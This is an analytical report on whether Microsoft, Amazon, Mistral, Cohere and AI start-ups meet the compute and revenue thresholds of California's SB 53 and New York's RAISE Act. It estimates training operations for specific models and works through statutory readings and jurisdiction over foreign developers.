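Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, released a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives both of the figures that the usual formula for training compute needs. The model is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion in "mid-training", a later stage that put more weight on science, mathematics and code. The total before reinforcement learning is:

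6 × (3.47 × 10^10) × (3.355 × 10^13) ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fourteenth of the 10^26 line.

The hardware figures support this. Microsoft used about 8,200 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the overhead it reported implies that the main run lasted about 510 hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if every chip had run at that speed throughout, the main run would have used only 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

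Reinforcement learning probably didn't add nearly enough compute to bring MAI-Thinking-1 to the threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have had to use 13 times as much compute as all the earlier training. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions of the model, for scientific reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. The largest of these jobs used 4,864 chips, most of them to generate attempts at problems. At the main run's average speed per chip, a job of that size would have needed about a year and a half to make up the difference, and three running at once would have needed six months. If later training had made up 85% of the total, the share Cursor reports for Composer 2.5, MAI-Thinking-1 would still have taken only 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

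Microsoft also avoided several practices that make compute hard to count. It trained the model from scratch, used no synthetic data in the original run, and did not distill from other companies' models. It trained a "ladder" of smaller models to test design choices, but their compute doesn't count towards this model's total because they are separate models.

Two earlier Microsoft models are also probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Microsoft disclosed that it used about 15,000 H100 chips to train MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, but not how many parameters or tokens. At 40% utilization, those chips would have performed between 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations in two to four months, and would have needed more than six months to reach the threshold. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026) also lists a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Microsoft trained further. R1's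 base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, so Microsoft would have had to add about 30 times as many to make it a frontier model.

### MAI-Base-2 and its successors

Microsoft's next base model came much closer to the compute threshold. MAI-Base-2, announced on 15 October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. The total training compute depends mainly on how fast the chips ran, and the table gives estimates under several assumptions.

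| Assumption | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Each chip ran at the average speed of Microsoft's previous main run | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| The same, increased in line with the efficiency gain reported for part of the model | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Microsoft used as many tokens per active parameter as before, or about 77 trillion in all | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| The chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 5.3 × 10^25 |
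| The chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The first three estimates are probably the best guide, because they start from what Microsoft achieved or chose last time. The efficiency gain in the second row comes from Le Monde Informatique, which reports that the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity rose from 24% to 35%. Together, these estimates put MAI-Base-2 at about a third of the threshold.

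To reach 10^26 operations in 38 days, each chip would have had to average 4.6 times its speed in the previous run. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could at most double the speed, which would raise the second estimate to 6.4 × 10^25. The run therefore probably stayed below the threshold, although the scenario in the last row of the table is conceivable. Microsoft's records would show whether the run crossed it.

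Microsoft's comparisons with other developers are of limited use in determining whether MAI-Base-2 is a frontier model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that the model took a quarter of the compute of the OpenAI model behind GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), relaying Business Insider. At that ratio, MAI-Base-2 is a frontier model only if OpenAI used more than 4 × 10^26 operations, which would be close to the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. OpenAI could have used that much, but Suleyman's remark doesn't show that it did.

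Suleyman also said that the model needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, which seems to be a claim about efficiency. Le Monde Informatique reports that MAI-Base-2 needs 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer operations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach comparable results, depending on the test. Microsoft used part of that saving to train a larger model, so dividing DeepSeek's total by 12 would not give Microsoft's total.

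Microsoft intends MAI-Base-2 as the base for its next generation of models, and any further training counts towards those models' totals. If the original run took 3.2 × 10^25 operations, a later model would cross the 10^26 threshold after another 6.8 × 10^25, about twice the original amount. The same chips running at the same speed could do that in about 80 days. Cursor has already used more than five times its base models' compute on later training, so using twice as much would not be extraordinary.

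Microsoft would become a large frontier developer when it began the stage of training that it intended to take a model's total compute past 10^26 operations. It could have done so already. Its training plans would show whether it has, but the amount of compute it plans to use for reinforcement learning need not appear in any public document.

On 17 November, Microsoft released seven more models, including two for coding and one for cybersecurity, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Each model's compute counts separately, so the seven together bring Microsoft no closer to the compute threshold than the largest does alone. The announcement compares the models with rivals on quality and price. For example, it puts MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. A low price may mean a model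 is cheap to run, but it doesn't show how much compute its training took.

If Microsoft built MAI Code 2 on MAI-Base-2, it had about 47 days for further training between the end of September and the release. Running all 16,000 chips for that long at the speed assumed above would have brought the total to about 7 × 10^25 operations. Microsoft could have used other chips to reach a larger total, but this estimate makes that less likely. The image model is even less likely to have passed the threshold. When Epoch AI reviewed large models in mid-2025, it found no image model that it believed had passed even 10^25 operations.

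Microsoft expects training runs to grow. In a June speech, reproduced in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI predicted "three more orders of magnitude" of compute for frontier models within a few years, a thousandfold increase. Microsoft would need only a fourteenfold increase over MAI-Thinking-1 to reach the compute threshold. But the prediction concerns the industry in general, and coverage under the statutes depends on what a developer intends for a particular model whose training has begun.

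### Microsoft's changes to OpenAI's models

Microsoft could also be covered already because of models it did not train from scratch. Microsoft's coding platform, GitHub, has offered Raptor mini, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini that Microsoft fine-tuned.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 mini, which may well be below the statutes' compute threshold because it is a small model. But if Microsoft has fine-tuned any OpenAI model above the threshold, Microsoft is already a large frontier developer under the cumulative reading of the statutes, though not under the person-specific reading.

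Unlike most companies that fine-tune other developers' models, Microsoft may be able to calculate the cumulative compute. 凤凰网 reports that Suleyman based the comparisons with OpenAI on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models. It would therefore be harder for Microsoft than for a hotel chain or an airline to argue that it couldn't have known the base model's compute.

### Amazon's Nova models

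Amazon introduced its Nova family in December 2024 and added Nova Premier, the largest model of that generation, in April 2025. Amazon's technical report on the first models lists the types of chip it used but gives no parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours, so neither formula can produce an estimate.

The best outside evidence is a list Epoch AI compiled in about mid-2025 of 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. The list includes no Microsoft or Amazon models. Amazon's absence is weaker evidence than Microsoft's, because Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven developers that it knew had enough hardware for very large training runs, including Microsoft but not Amazon. It examined other developers only briefly and relied on test scores to find any large models it had missed.

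Epoch AI also counted 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 operations but couldn't confidently rule out, so absence from the main list is weak evidence that every Nova model was below 10^25. It is stronger evidence that they were all below the legal line of 10^26. A Nova model at that line would have had about ten times as much compute as the lowest entries on the list, and Epoch AI would probably have noticed its test scores. Epoch AI's estimates from scores are rarely wrong by as much as a factor of ten. The Nova models released by mid-2025 were therefore probably below the legal line, although no public figure confirms it.

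In early 2024, James Hamilton, a senior engineer at Amazon, described a training run for a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. Hamilton said the run used 13,760 Nvidia A100 chips for 48 days, which gives the same total at 27% utilization. The run predates Nova, so it shows only the scale at which Amazon started.

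This evidence doesn't cover Amazon's newer models. Amazon announced its Nova 2 family in December 2025, after Epoch AI's review, and the RAISE Act takes effect three years after Hamilton's talk. If Amazon's largest runs had grown as fast as those of the leading developers, about fivefold a year, they would have passed 10^26 operations by early 2026. That growth rate is unproven for Amazon, which has seemed to follow the leaders at some distance, but the possibility means that old estimates aren't enough to determine Amazon's status.

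Amazon has enough hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations, but that doesn't show it has carried one out for a model of its own. Its Trainium2 chip has a peak speed of about 6.7 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, about 48,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in three months. Amazon has built a group of data centers for Anthropic with nearly ten times that many.

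Whether Amazon is covered is therefore unresolved, though its models up to mid-2025 were probably below the compute threshold. The parameter count and training token count of the largest Nova model would mostly settle the question.

### What the companies' documents show

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Each framework describes how the company will test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. In July 2025, Amazon also published an assessment of Nova Premier under its framework and concluded that the model was safe to release.

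These documents don't show that SB 53 covers the companies, though they closely resemble what the law requires of large frontier developers. They follow from promises that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which had no compute threshold. A company could sign and publish a framework without having trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Business customers also ask about such policies, and a company that expects to train larger models later has good reason to write one early.

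A new Microsoft framework could also be a response to EU law, so it would not by itself show that SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers the company. On the estimates above, MAI-Base-2 is below the two state laws' compute threshold but above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, beyond which providers must assess and reduce systemic risks.

A framework that a company expressly issues under SB 53, like xAI's of December 2025, is much stronger evidence, but its wording matters. A statement that "we publish this framework as a large frontier developer" would amount to an admission, while a promise to comply with SB 53 "where applicable" would leave the question open. A transparency report for a named model would be even stronger evidence, because it would show which model the company believed had crossed the threshold.

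Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is evidence to the contrary. A model card can serve as the transparency report under SB 53, but this one lacks several required items. Microsoft marked the entries for supported languages, output formats and acceptable use policy as information "the provider has not supplied". The card also doesn't mention SB 53.

If Microsoft considered this a frontier model, it missed an easy way to comply. It may have published the missing items elsewhere, and the card dates from a private preview, which could fall under the exception for giving a model to others mainly for evaluation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the model entered public preview in August 2026 and became available to customers through Microsoft's Foundry service, which makes the exception harder to apply from then on. The most likely explanation for the gaps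 is that Microsoft didn't think SB 53 required a report, which the compute estimate also suggests.

### Hosting and investing

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and uses them in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. Selling or using another company's models does not make either company a frontier developer, because the definition depends on who trained the model.

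Investing in a developer does not by itself bring a company under either act, because neither act treats a company as having trained a model that its affiliate trained. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Even if one of these minority stakes amounted to control, the definitions would only add the investor's revenue to the developer's, and OpenAI and Anthropic each exceed the $500 million threshold on their own.

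Amazon is more involved in Anthropic's training than an ordinary investor would be, because it designs and runs many of the chips that Anthropic trains on. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so someone could argue that the two companies train Claude together. The argument seems weak if Anthropic decides what to train and Amazon supplies the computing power, because the same reasoning would make almost every cloud provider a developer. It would be stronger if Amazon's engineers helped plan a particular model or the two companies shared ownership of it.

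### Whether a covered host must report on other developers' models

This could change if Microsoft or Amazon became a frontier developer by training its own model. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when "deploying a new frontier model", and in AGORA's copy of the act, the definition of "deploy" covers giving third parties access to "a frontier model". Neither phrase is limited to models that the developer trained.

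Read literally, this would require Microsoft to publish a report each time it added another company's new frontier model to Azure. Suppose Microsoft trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 and then starts selling a new OpenAI model. Microsoft would be a frontier developer making a frontier model, OpenAI's, available to third parties.

The drafters used narrower words elsewhere. A large frontier developer's framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and incident reports concern "its frontier models". A lawyer for the state could argue that the drafters knew how to limit a duty to a developer's own models and chose not to for transparency reports.

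The rest of the act supports the narrower reading. The framework must explain how a large developer decides when "its frontier models" have changed enough to need a new transparency report, which makes sense only if the reports concern the developer's own models. The report must also give the website of "the frontier developer" and a way to contact it, which would be of little use to the public if that developer were only a cloud company selling the model. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and the framework doesn't have to apply to models that other companies trained.

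The literal reading would also produce odd results. If two cloud companies sold the same OpenAI model, only the one that had trained an unrelated frontier model would have to report on the OpenAI model. That company would need to know the training compute of every model in its catalog, which many developers keep secret. A court would probably conclude that the duty covers only a developer's own models, including any it did not originally train but has modified enough to count as having trained.

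If a court took the literal reading instead, the extra work would be modest. The basic report has seven items, most of which a host could copy from the original developer's model card. The risk summaries would be harder, but a host that had not assessed the model under its own framework might have nothing to summarize. The main danger for a large host would be a penalty of up to $1 million for each report it had failed to publish.

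The incident rules leave another gap because the duty to report falls on the model's developer. If thieves stole the parameters of an OpenAI model from Microsoft's servers and someone was hurt as a result, Microsoft might be the first to know, but California's 15-day deadline would run from when OpenAI discovered the incident. SB 53 doesn't require a host to tell the developer or the state, though a contract between the two companies might. Members of the public, presumably including hosts, can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

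### New York's "large frontier model"

New York's registration rules contain broader wording that could cover hosts even if they have never trained a frontier model. Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) requires large frontier developers to register, but the penalty in subdivision 5 applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in part in New York without a current disclosure.

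The act defines neither "large frontier model" nor "operate". If a large frontier model is any model that belongs to a large frontier developer, then Claude and OpenAI's leading models qualify. Amazon deploys Claude, Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models, and both companies are persons. On the broadest reading, DIGIT could fine each of them $1,000 a day for failing to register.

That reading conflicts with the words "as required by this section". Section 1428 requires only large frontier developers to file a disclosure, so no other company can fail to file one that it requires. The way the penalty is calculated also counts against that reading. The first part accrues for each day that "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required by this section", and the second part equals the assessments owed, which only large frontier developers owe.

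A reading between these two is possible. Subdivision 5 refers to deploying a model "without a current disclosure filed with the office", but doesn't specify who must have filed it. A host might therefore be liable only if the model's own developer had not registered. Amazon could then sell Claude without being liable as long as Anthropic was on the list of registered developers, which DIGIT has to publish. This would give hosts a reason to check the list, and it would help DIGIT deal with a foreign developer that ignored the law but sold its models through an American cloud. But this reading depends on treating the host as the entity that failed to file, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section.

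The simplest explanation is that "large frontier model" is a drafting mistake for a frontier model of a large frontier developer. The subdivision seems loosely drafted in at least one other place. The duty to register applies to models in New York "in whole or in part", but the penalty refers only to those there "in part", so read literally it would exempt a company that did everything inside the state. Courts are usually reluctant to impose a penalty based on an undefined term, especially if that would extend a law beyond the companies it regulates.

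Even the widest reading would cost a host little. A penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, and a company could stop it by filing a form, if DIGIT would accept one from a company that is not a large frontier developer. The wording would no longer matter for Microsoft once it crossed the compute threshold with a model that reached New York, because it would then have to register in its own right. It would need only one disclosure statement, because the statement identifies the developer and its owners and does not list the models it sells.

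## Mistral, Cohere and the reach of the laws over foreign developers

Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, train general-purpose language models and sell them to businesses in many countries. Neither appears to have used 10^26 operations to train any model, so neither seems to have duties under SB 53 today. But both have announced funding rounds since September 2026 that could pay for a training run of that size. Whether California or New York could then enforce its law against them depends on where they do business and how they release their models.

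### Where a developer has to be

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, with no requirement about where that person is located. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), Baker Botts notes that the law isn't limited to developers based in California and expects the state to apply it to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. Clifford Chance's *SB 53* (2025) describes the law as affecting developers that make a frontier model "publicly available to Californians".

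The statute is broader than that description, because some of its duties begin with training, before any release. But California courts presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature shows that it meant to, and SB 53 doesn't state that intent. A company that trained a frontier model in France and offered it only in Europe would therefore have a strong defense. If the company sold access to a customer in San Francisco, California would be regulating a sale within the state.

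SB 53's whistleblower rules probably depend on where the employee works. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees for the days they worked in California. By the same logic, if Mistral trained a frontier model, the law would protect a safety engineer in its Palo Alto office but probably not a colleague in Paris.

New York's act is more explicit. Under section 1425, a frontier model need only be developed, deployed or operating partly in the state. Cohere has an office in New York City. If researchers there helped train a frontier model, Cohere would have developed it partly in New York, even if all the chips were in Canada.

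Under the New York State Legislature's text, deployment includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Selling a New York bank access to a model over the internet fits that wording, as does offering the bank the model's weights to download.

"Operating" is broader, because section 1425 doesn't say who must operate the model. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight frontier model in London and later moves its copy to servers in Manhattan. The model is now operating in New York, although its developer may not know the bank has it. The registration rule in section 1428 is narrower, because it applies when a large frontier developer itself would "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. If the bank's copy were the only link with New York, the developer might have to report incidents but not to register.

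### What a state needs to enforce its law

A court also needs authority over the company itself. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear any claim against a company headquartered or incorporated there, but this doesn't apply to Mistral or Cohere in California or New York. The courts can hear a claim against any other company if it deliberately did business in the state and the claim relates to that business. Paying customers, local sales staff and contracts to supply services there all help to show this. Mistral reports that Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested its newest large model, but Booz Allen is based in Virginia, so the work doesn't by itself connect Mistral with California or New York.

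Selling only over the internet protects a foreign developer from being sued in California less than it used to. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian company Shopify in California for collecting data from his phone while he was shopping in the state. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else, but the court held that it could be sued there without having singled the state out. A developer that knowingly sells model access to Californians would find it hard to argue that its case is different.

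A foreign developer could also argue that a state may not regulate what happens in France or Canada. The US Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California rule on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states. The Court declined to strike down state laws merely because they have practical effects elsewhere.

Collecting a penalty may be harder than winning the case. Courts in most countries, including France and Canada, generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. California or New York would have to look for assets in the United States, such as a bank account, an American subsidiary or money that American customers owe. A company with a growing American business has plenty of these, but one whose only link to the country is a downloadable file may have none.

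### Withdrawing from a state

A developer could try to avoid New York's law by not offering its frontier models there. This is easy if the model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, because they can close accounts and block connections. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks.

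Mistral couldn't withdraw Large 4 from New York in the same way, because it released the model's weights in October 2026. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", a point he made to reassure customers who fear losing a supplier. If Large 4 were a frontier model, every copy still running in the state would keep it within the scope of section 1425.

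Withdrawing from New York could still help the developer in court. A developer with no customers, staff or contracts there might fall within the act's wording but outside the authority of the state's courts, because other people's use of a downloaded copy doesn't count as the developer's own business in the state. A license that excluded users in New York would support that defense. Meta's 2024 license for Llama 3.2 similarly withheld rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU.

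Mistral would also have to change how it distributes its weights. It publishes them through Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York City, and an agreement with a New York company to distribute the model is itself a contact with the state.

A developer that released a frontier model in January without a transparency report couldn't cure the breach by leaving the market in March. California's law has no territorial clause that a withdrawing developer could rely on. Withdrawing from California would mainly end the sales that give the state a reason to apply its law and give its courts the authority to do so.

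Few developers would have reason to go this far. The basic transparency report is short, and New York's banks are among the world's largest buyers of business software. Even a $3 million penalty might be less than the sales a developer would give up.

### Mistral's training compute

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023. Its largest model, Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives a rounder figure of 4,000 chips and a training time of roughly two months. Mistral then spent three weeks on reinforcement learning before it released the weights.

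Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, so the following estimates are based mainly on the hardware. They assume that all 3,800 chips ran for the whole 81 days, including the later reinforcement learning.

| Assumption | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Mistral used 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did in MAI-Thinking-1's original run | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Each chip ran at the average speed of that Microsoft run | 1.1 × 10^25 |
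| The chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| The chips ran at 60% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Even the estimate in the last row, which combines the faster arithmetic with the top of the usual utilization range, is below 10^26. Franzen's chip count would raise it only to 8.4 × 10^25. The power supply is also consistent with 3,800 chips. Stock said Mistral trained the model on a 10-megawatt cluster, which allows about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, a plausible amount once cooling and networking are included. Large 4 could have exceeded 10^26 only if Mistral had used many more chips elsewhere, for example to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

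Mistral's earlier models were also probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It trained Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would have taken more than two and a half years to reach the threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations for the first Mistral Large, based on the training cost and a French cloud provider's prices, and 2.1 × 10^25 for Large 2. It labels both estimates "low-precision". But Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, and would have needed about 136 trillion training tokens to reach the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, several times what developers were using in 2024.

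Mistral may soon have enough hardware to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. In March 2026, the company borrowed $830 million to equip a data center near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If it used all of them for one training run, it would reach the threshold in about three months at 40% utilization, or in just under seven months at the speed of Microsoft's run. It probably wouldn't use all of them, because it also rents out computing power and serves customers.

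Mistral raised another €3 billion in September, partly to expand its computing capacity "for training powerful models", according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Co-founder Guillaume Lample told Franzen that even larger models would follow Large 4.

Mistral could also pass the threshold of 10^26 operations without training a new model from scratch. It plans to build a new generation of specialized models on Large 4, and it reports that the gains from reinforcement learning show "no signs of saturation". If Large 4 took 2.7 × 10^25 operations, a successor built on it would need another 7.3 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. The 13,800 new chips could supply that in about two months at 40% utilization.

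### Mistral's revenue

In February 2026, chief executive Arthur Mensch told the *Financial Times* that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. He expected it to exceed $1 billion by the end of the year. Actual revenue for 2025 must have been far lower than $400 million, since sales were small when the year began. If sales grew by the same amount each month, the total would have been around $200 million. With a frontier training run in 2026, Mistral would therefore have counted as a smaller frontier developer.

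If Mistral's run rate rose steadily from $400 million in January 2026 to $1 billion in December, its revenue for the calendar year would be about $700 million. Mistral could miss its target by a wide margin and still pass the threshold, because even a steady rise to $600 million would bring in $500 million over the year. On these numbers, it will probably meet the revenue test in 2027.

Mistral's investors probably don't affect whether it meets the $500 million revenue threshold. Samsung Electronics led the September funding round, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the one before. Each earns far more than that a year, so Mistral would meet the threshold if either controlled it. But the whole September round bought at most about 14% of Mistral, shared among many investors, and ASML bought about 11% in 2025. Without unusual voting rights or vetoes, neither company would be an affiliate.

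### Cohere's Command models

Cohere designs its main language models, called Command, for companies and governments. Many of these customers run the models on their own computers, which gives Cohere a commercial reason to keep them small. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Cohere doesn't appear to have published the number of training tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 10^25 operations, and Cohere would have needed about 150 trillion tokens to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26.

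No Cohere model appears in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is modest evidence that Cohere had not reached 10^26, because Epoch AI examined the company only briefly, but a model at ten times the list's cutoff would have been hard to miss. Cost is further evidence, since a run of 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $139 million, more than half of even the highest figure for Cohere's 2025 revenue. The training compute of later Command models is harder to estimate without their active parameter and token counts.

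Cohere has often used "frontier" as a marketing term for its products, including its Embed 5 models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search engines. A model that produces only such numbers might not even be general enough to qualify as a foundation model.

Money is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, or about $5 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). It also plans to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. At roughly $60,000 per chip, the price implied by Mistral's loan, that would buy about 20,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in two months at 40% utilization.

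### Cohere's revenue and its merger

Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million, citing CNBC. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes the same amount as annual recurring revenue, the annualized rate of subscriptions and other repeat sales. If that is right, Cohere's total revenue for the calendar year was probably lower, unless it had large one-off sales. Either way, its revenue was well below $500 million.

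Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, according to Dina. If it was running at $240 million a year at the end of 2025 and grew at that pace throughout 2026, it would have reached about $500 million a year by the end of September. Revenue for the whole of 2026 would be only about $400 million, so Cohere would remain below the threshold in 2027 and probably pass it in 2028. Faster growth or large one-off contracts could bring this forward by a year.

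On 16 September 2026, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Cohere said at the time that the deal still needed final regulatory approval. The combination should make little difference under either law. According to 中财网, Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI. Its smaller models would not bring any Cohere model closer to the compute threshold.

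Aleph Alpha's backer, Schwarz Group, matters more because its annual sales exceed €175 billion. If the German retailer, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, controlled Cohere, Cohere would meet the revenue test many times over. Schwarz had committed $600 million to Cohere and led its October round, but that money would buy only about 2.4% of the company if the round reached $5 billion. Schwarz would also receive something for its shares in Aleph Alpha, though probably not nearly enough to give it control of Cohere.

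Schwarz will also supply computing power to the merged company, and is building a data center in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. An investor that is a major supplier has more influence than its votes alone give it. The supply contracts would therefore matter in a dispute over control, although supplying computing power isn't control by itself.

The Canadian government has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere for a stake of less than 5%. Cohere made commitments in return and plans to keep its headquarters in Canada. Even if those terms gave the Canadian government some control, New York would have difficulty treating it as an affiliate. An affiliate must be a "person", which the RAISE Act defines to include individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", but not governments.

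### Why EU status doesn't settle the question

Several Mistral models are close to or above 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold in the California and New York laws is ten times higher. If Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, it was at about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Because the two systems treat synthetic data differently, a developer could also properly report a higher total in Brussels than in Sacramento.

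If a developer can show that all its models are below the European threshold of 10^25 operations, they are also below the American threshold of 10^26.

Mistral and Cohere both made the Seoul commitments in 2024 and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. These voluntary commitments also don't show that either company has trained a frontier model, since a company could make them without having done so.

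### What would bring each company in

Both companies fall outside the laws today because of the compute test. Either would be covered once it started training a model that it intended to take past 10^26 operations. The company's size class would then depend mainly on the date.

| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on compute | Large 4 probably took between 9 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations | No known model near 10^26, but few figures |
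| Would become a smaller frontier developer if | It began such training before the end of 2026 | It began such training in 2027 and its 2026 revenue was no more than $500 million |
| Would become a large frontier developer if | It began such training in 2027 and its 2026 revenue was above $500 million | It began such training after a calendar year with revenue above $500 million, or while a company with that much revenue controlled it |

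Starting to train a model might bring a foreign developer few duties in practice. If Mistral trained its first frontier model in France, with no help from staff in New York, the RAISE Act wouldn't apply to that model until someone deployed or operated it in the state. In California, the whistleblower rules could protect safety staff in a local office from the first day of training, but Mistral wouldn't have to publish a transparency report until it released the model.

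## Start-ups, chip and software companies, and universities

For most other developers, coverage depends on a single test, which varies by type of developer. Well-funded start-ups can afford a frontier training run but rarely say whether they have begun one. Nvidia, Apple and other large companies have annual revenue far above $500 million, so their coverage depends only on how much compute they use for training. Some makers of video, biology or driving models may not have a foundation model. New York exempts certain academic research.

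### Start-ups with large funds and small sales

No public evidence shows that Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence has begun a training run above 10^26 operations. If one of them has, it is probably a smaller frontier developer, because none appears to have earned $500 million in 2025.

Reflection has the best-documented means of crossing the compute threshold. It released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. Turing Post (2026), a technology newsletter, reports that Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Training it on even 45 trillion tokens would have taken only 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and reaching the threshold would have required about 712 trillion tokens. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection also used intensive reinforcement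 learning. But the forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Reflection presented Beam as a quick preview, trained in under four weeks on relatively modest compute.

Reflection's next model could be much larger. Since July 2026, the company has owed SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month for access to Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the equivalent of more than 300,000 H100s. At that rate, Reflection's payments would buy the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 80 days at 40% utilization. But Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. At $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, Reflection could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks.

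FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned to release a larger model in early 2027. If that is still the plan, training has probably begun, but Reflection's records would be needed to establish how much compute it intends to use. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. If Reflection lost the chips and abandoned the run before it reached 10^26 operations, it would seem to fall outside both laws again.

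Reflection has its headquarters in New York (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). If its staff there were training a frontier model on 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act would apply from that day, even if nobody outside the company had used the model. Reflection would probably count as a smaller frontier developer throughout 2027, since it still offers Beam through a free public beta and is unlikely to have earned $500 million in 2026. A takeover by Nvidia would probably make it a large frontier developer immediately. Turing Post mentions October reports of investment or acquisition talks between the two companies, but no completed deal.

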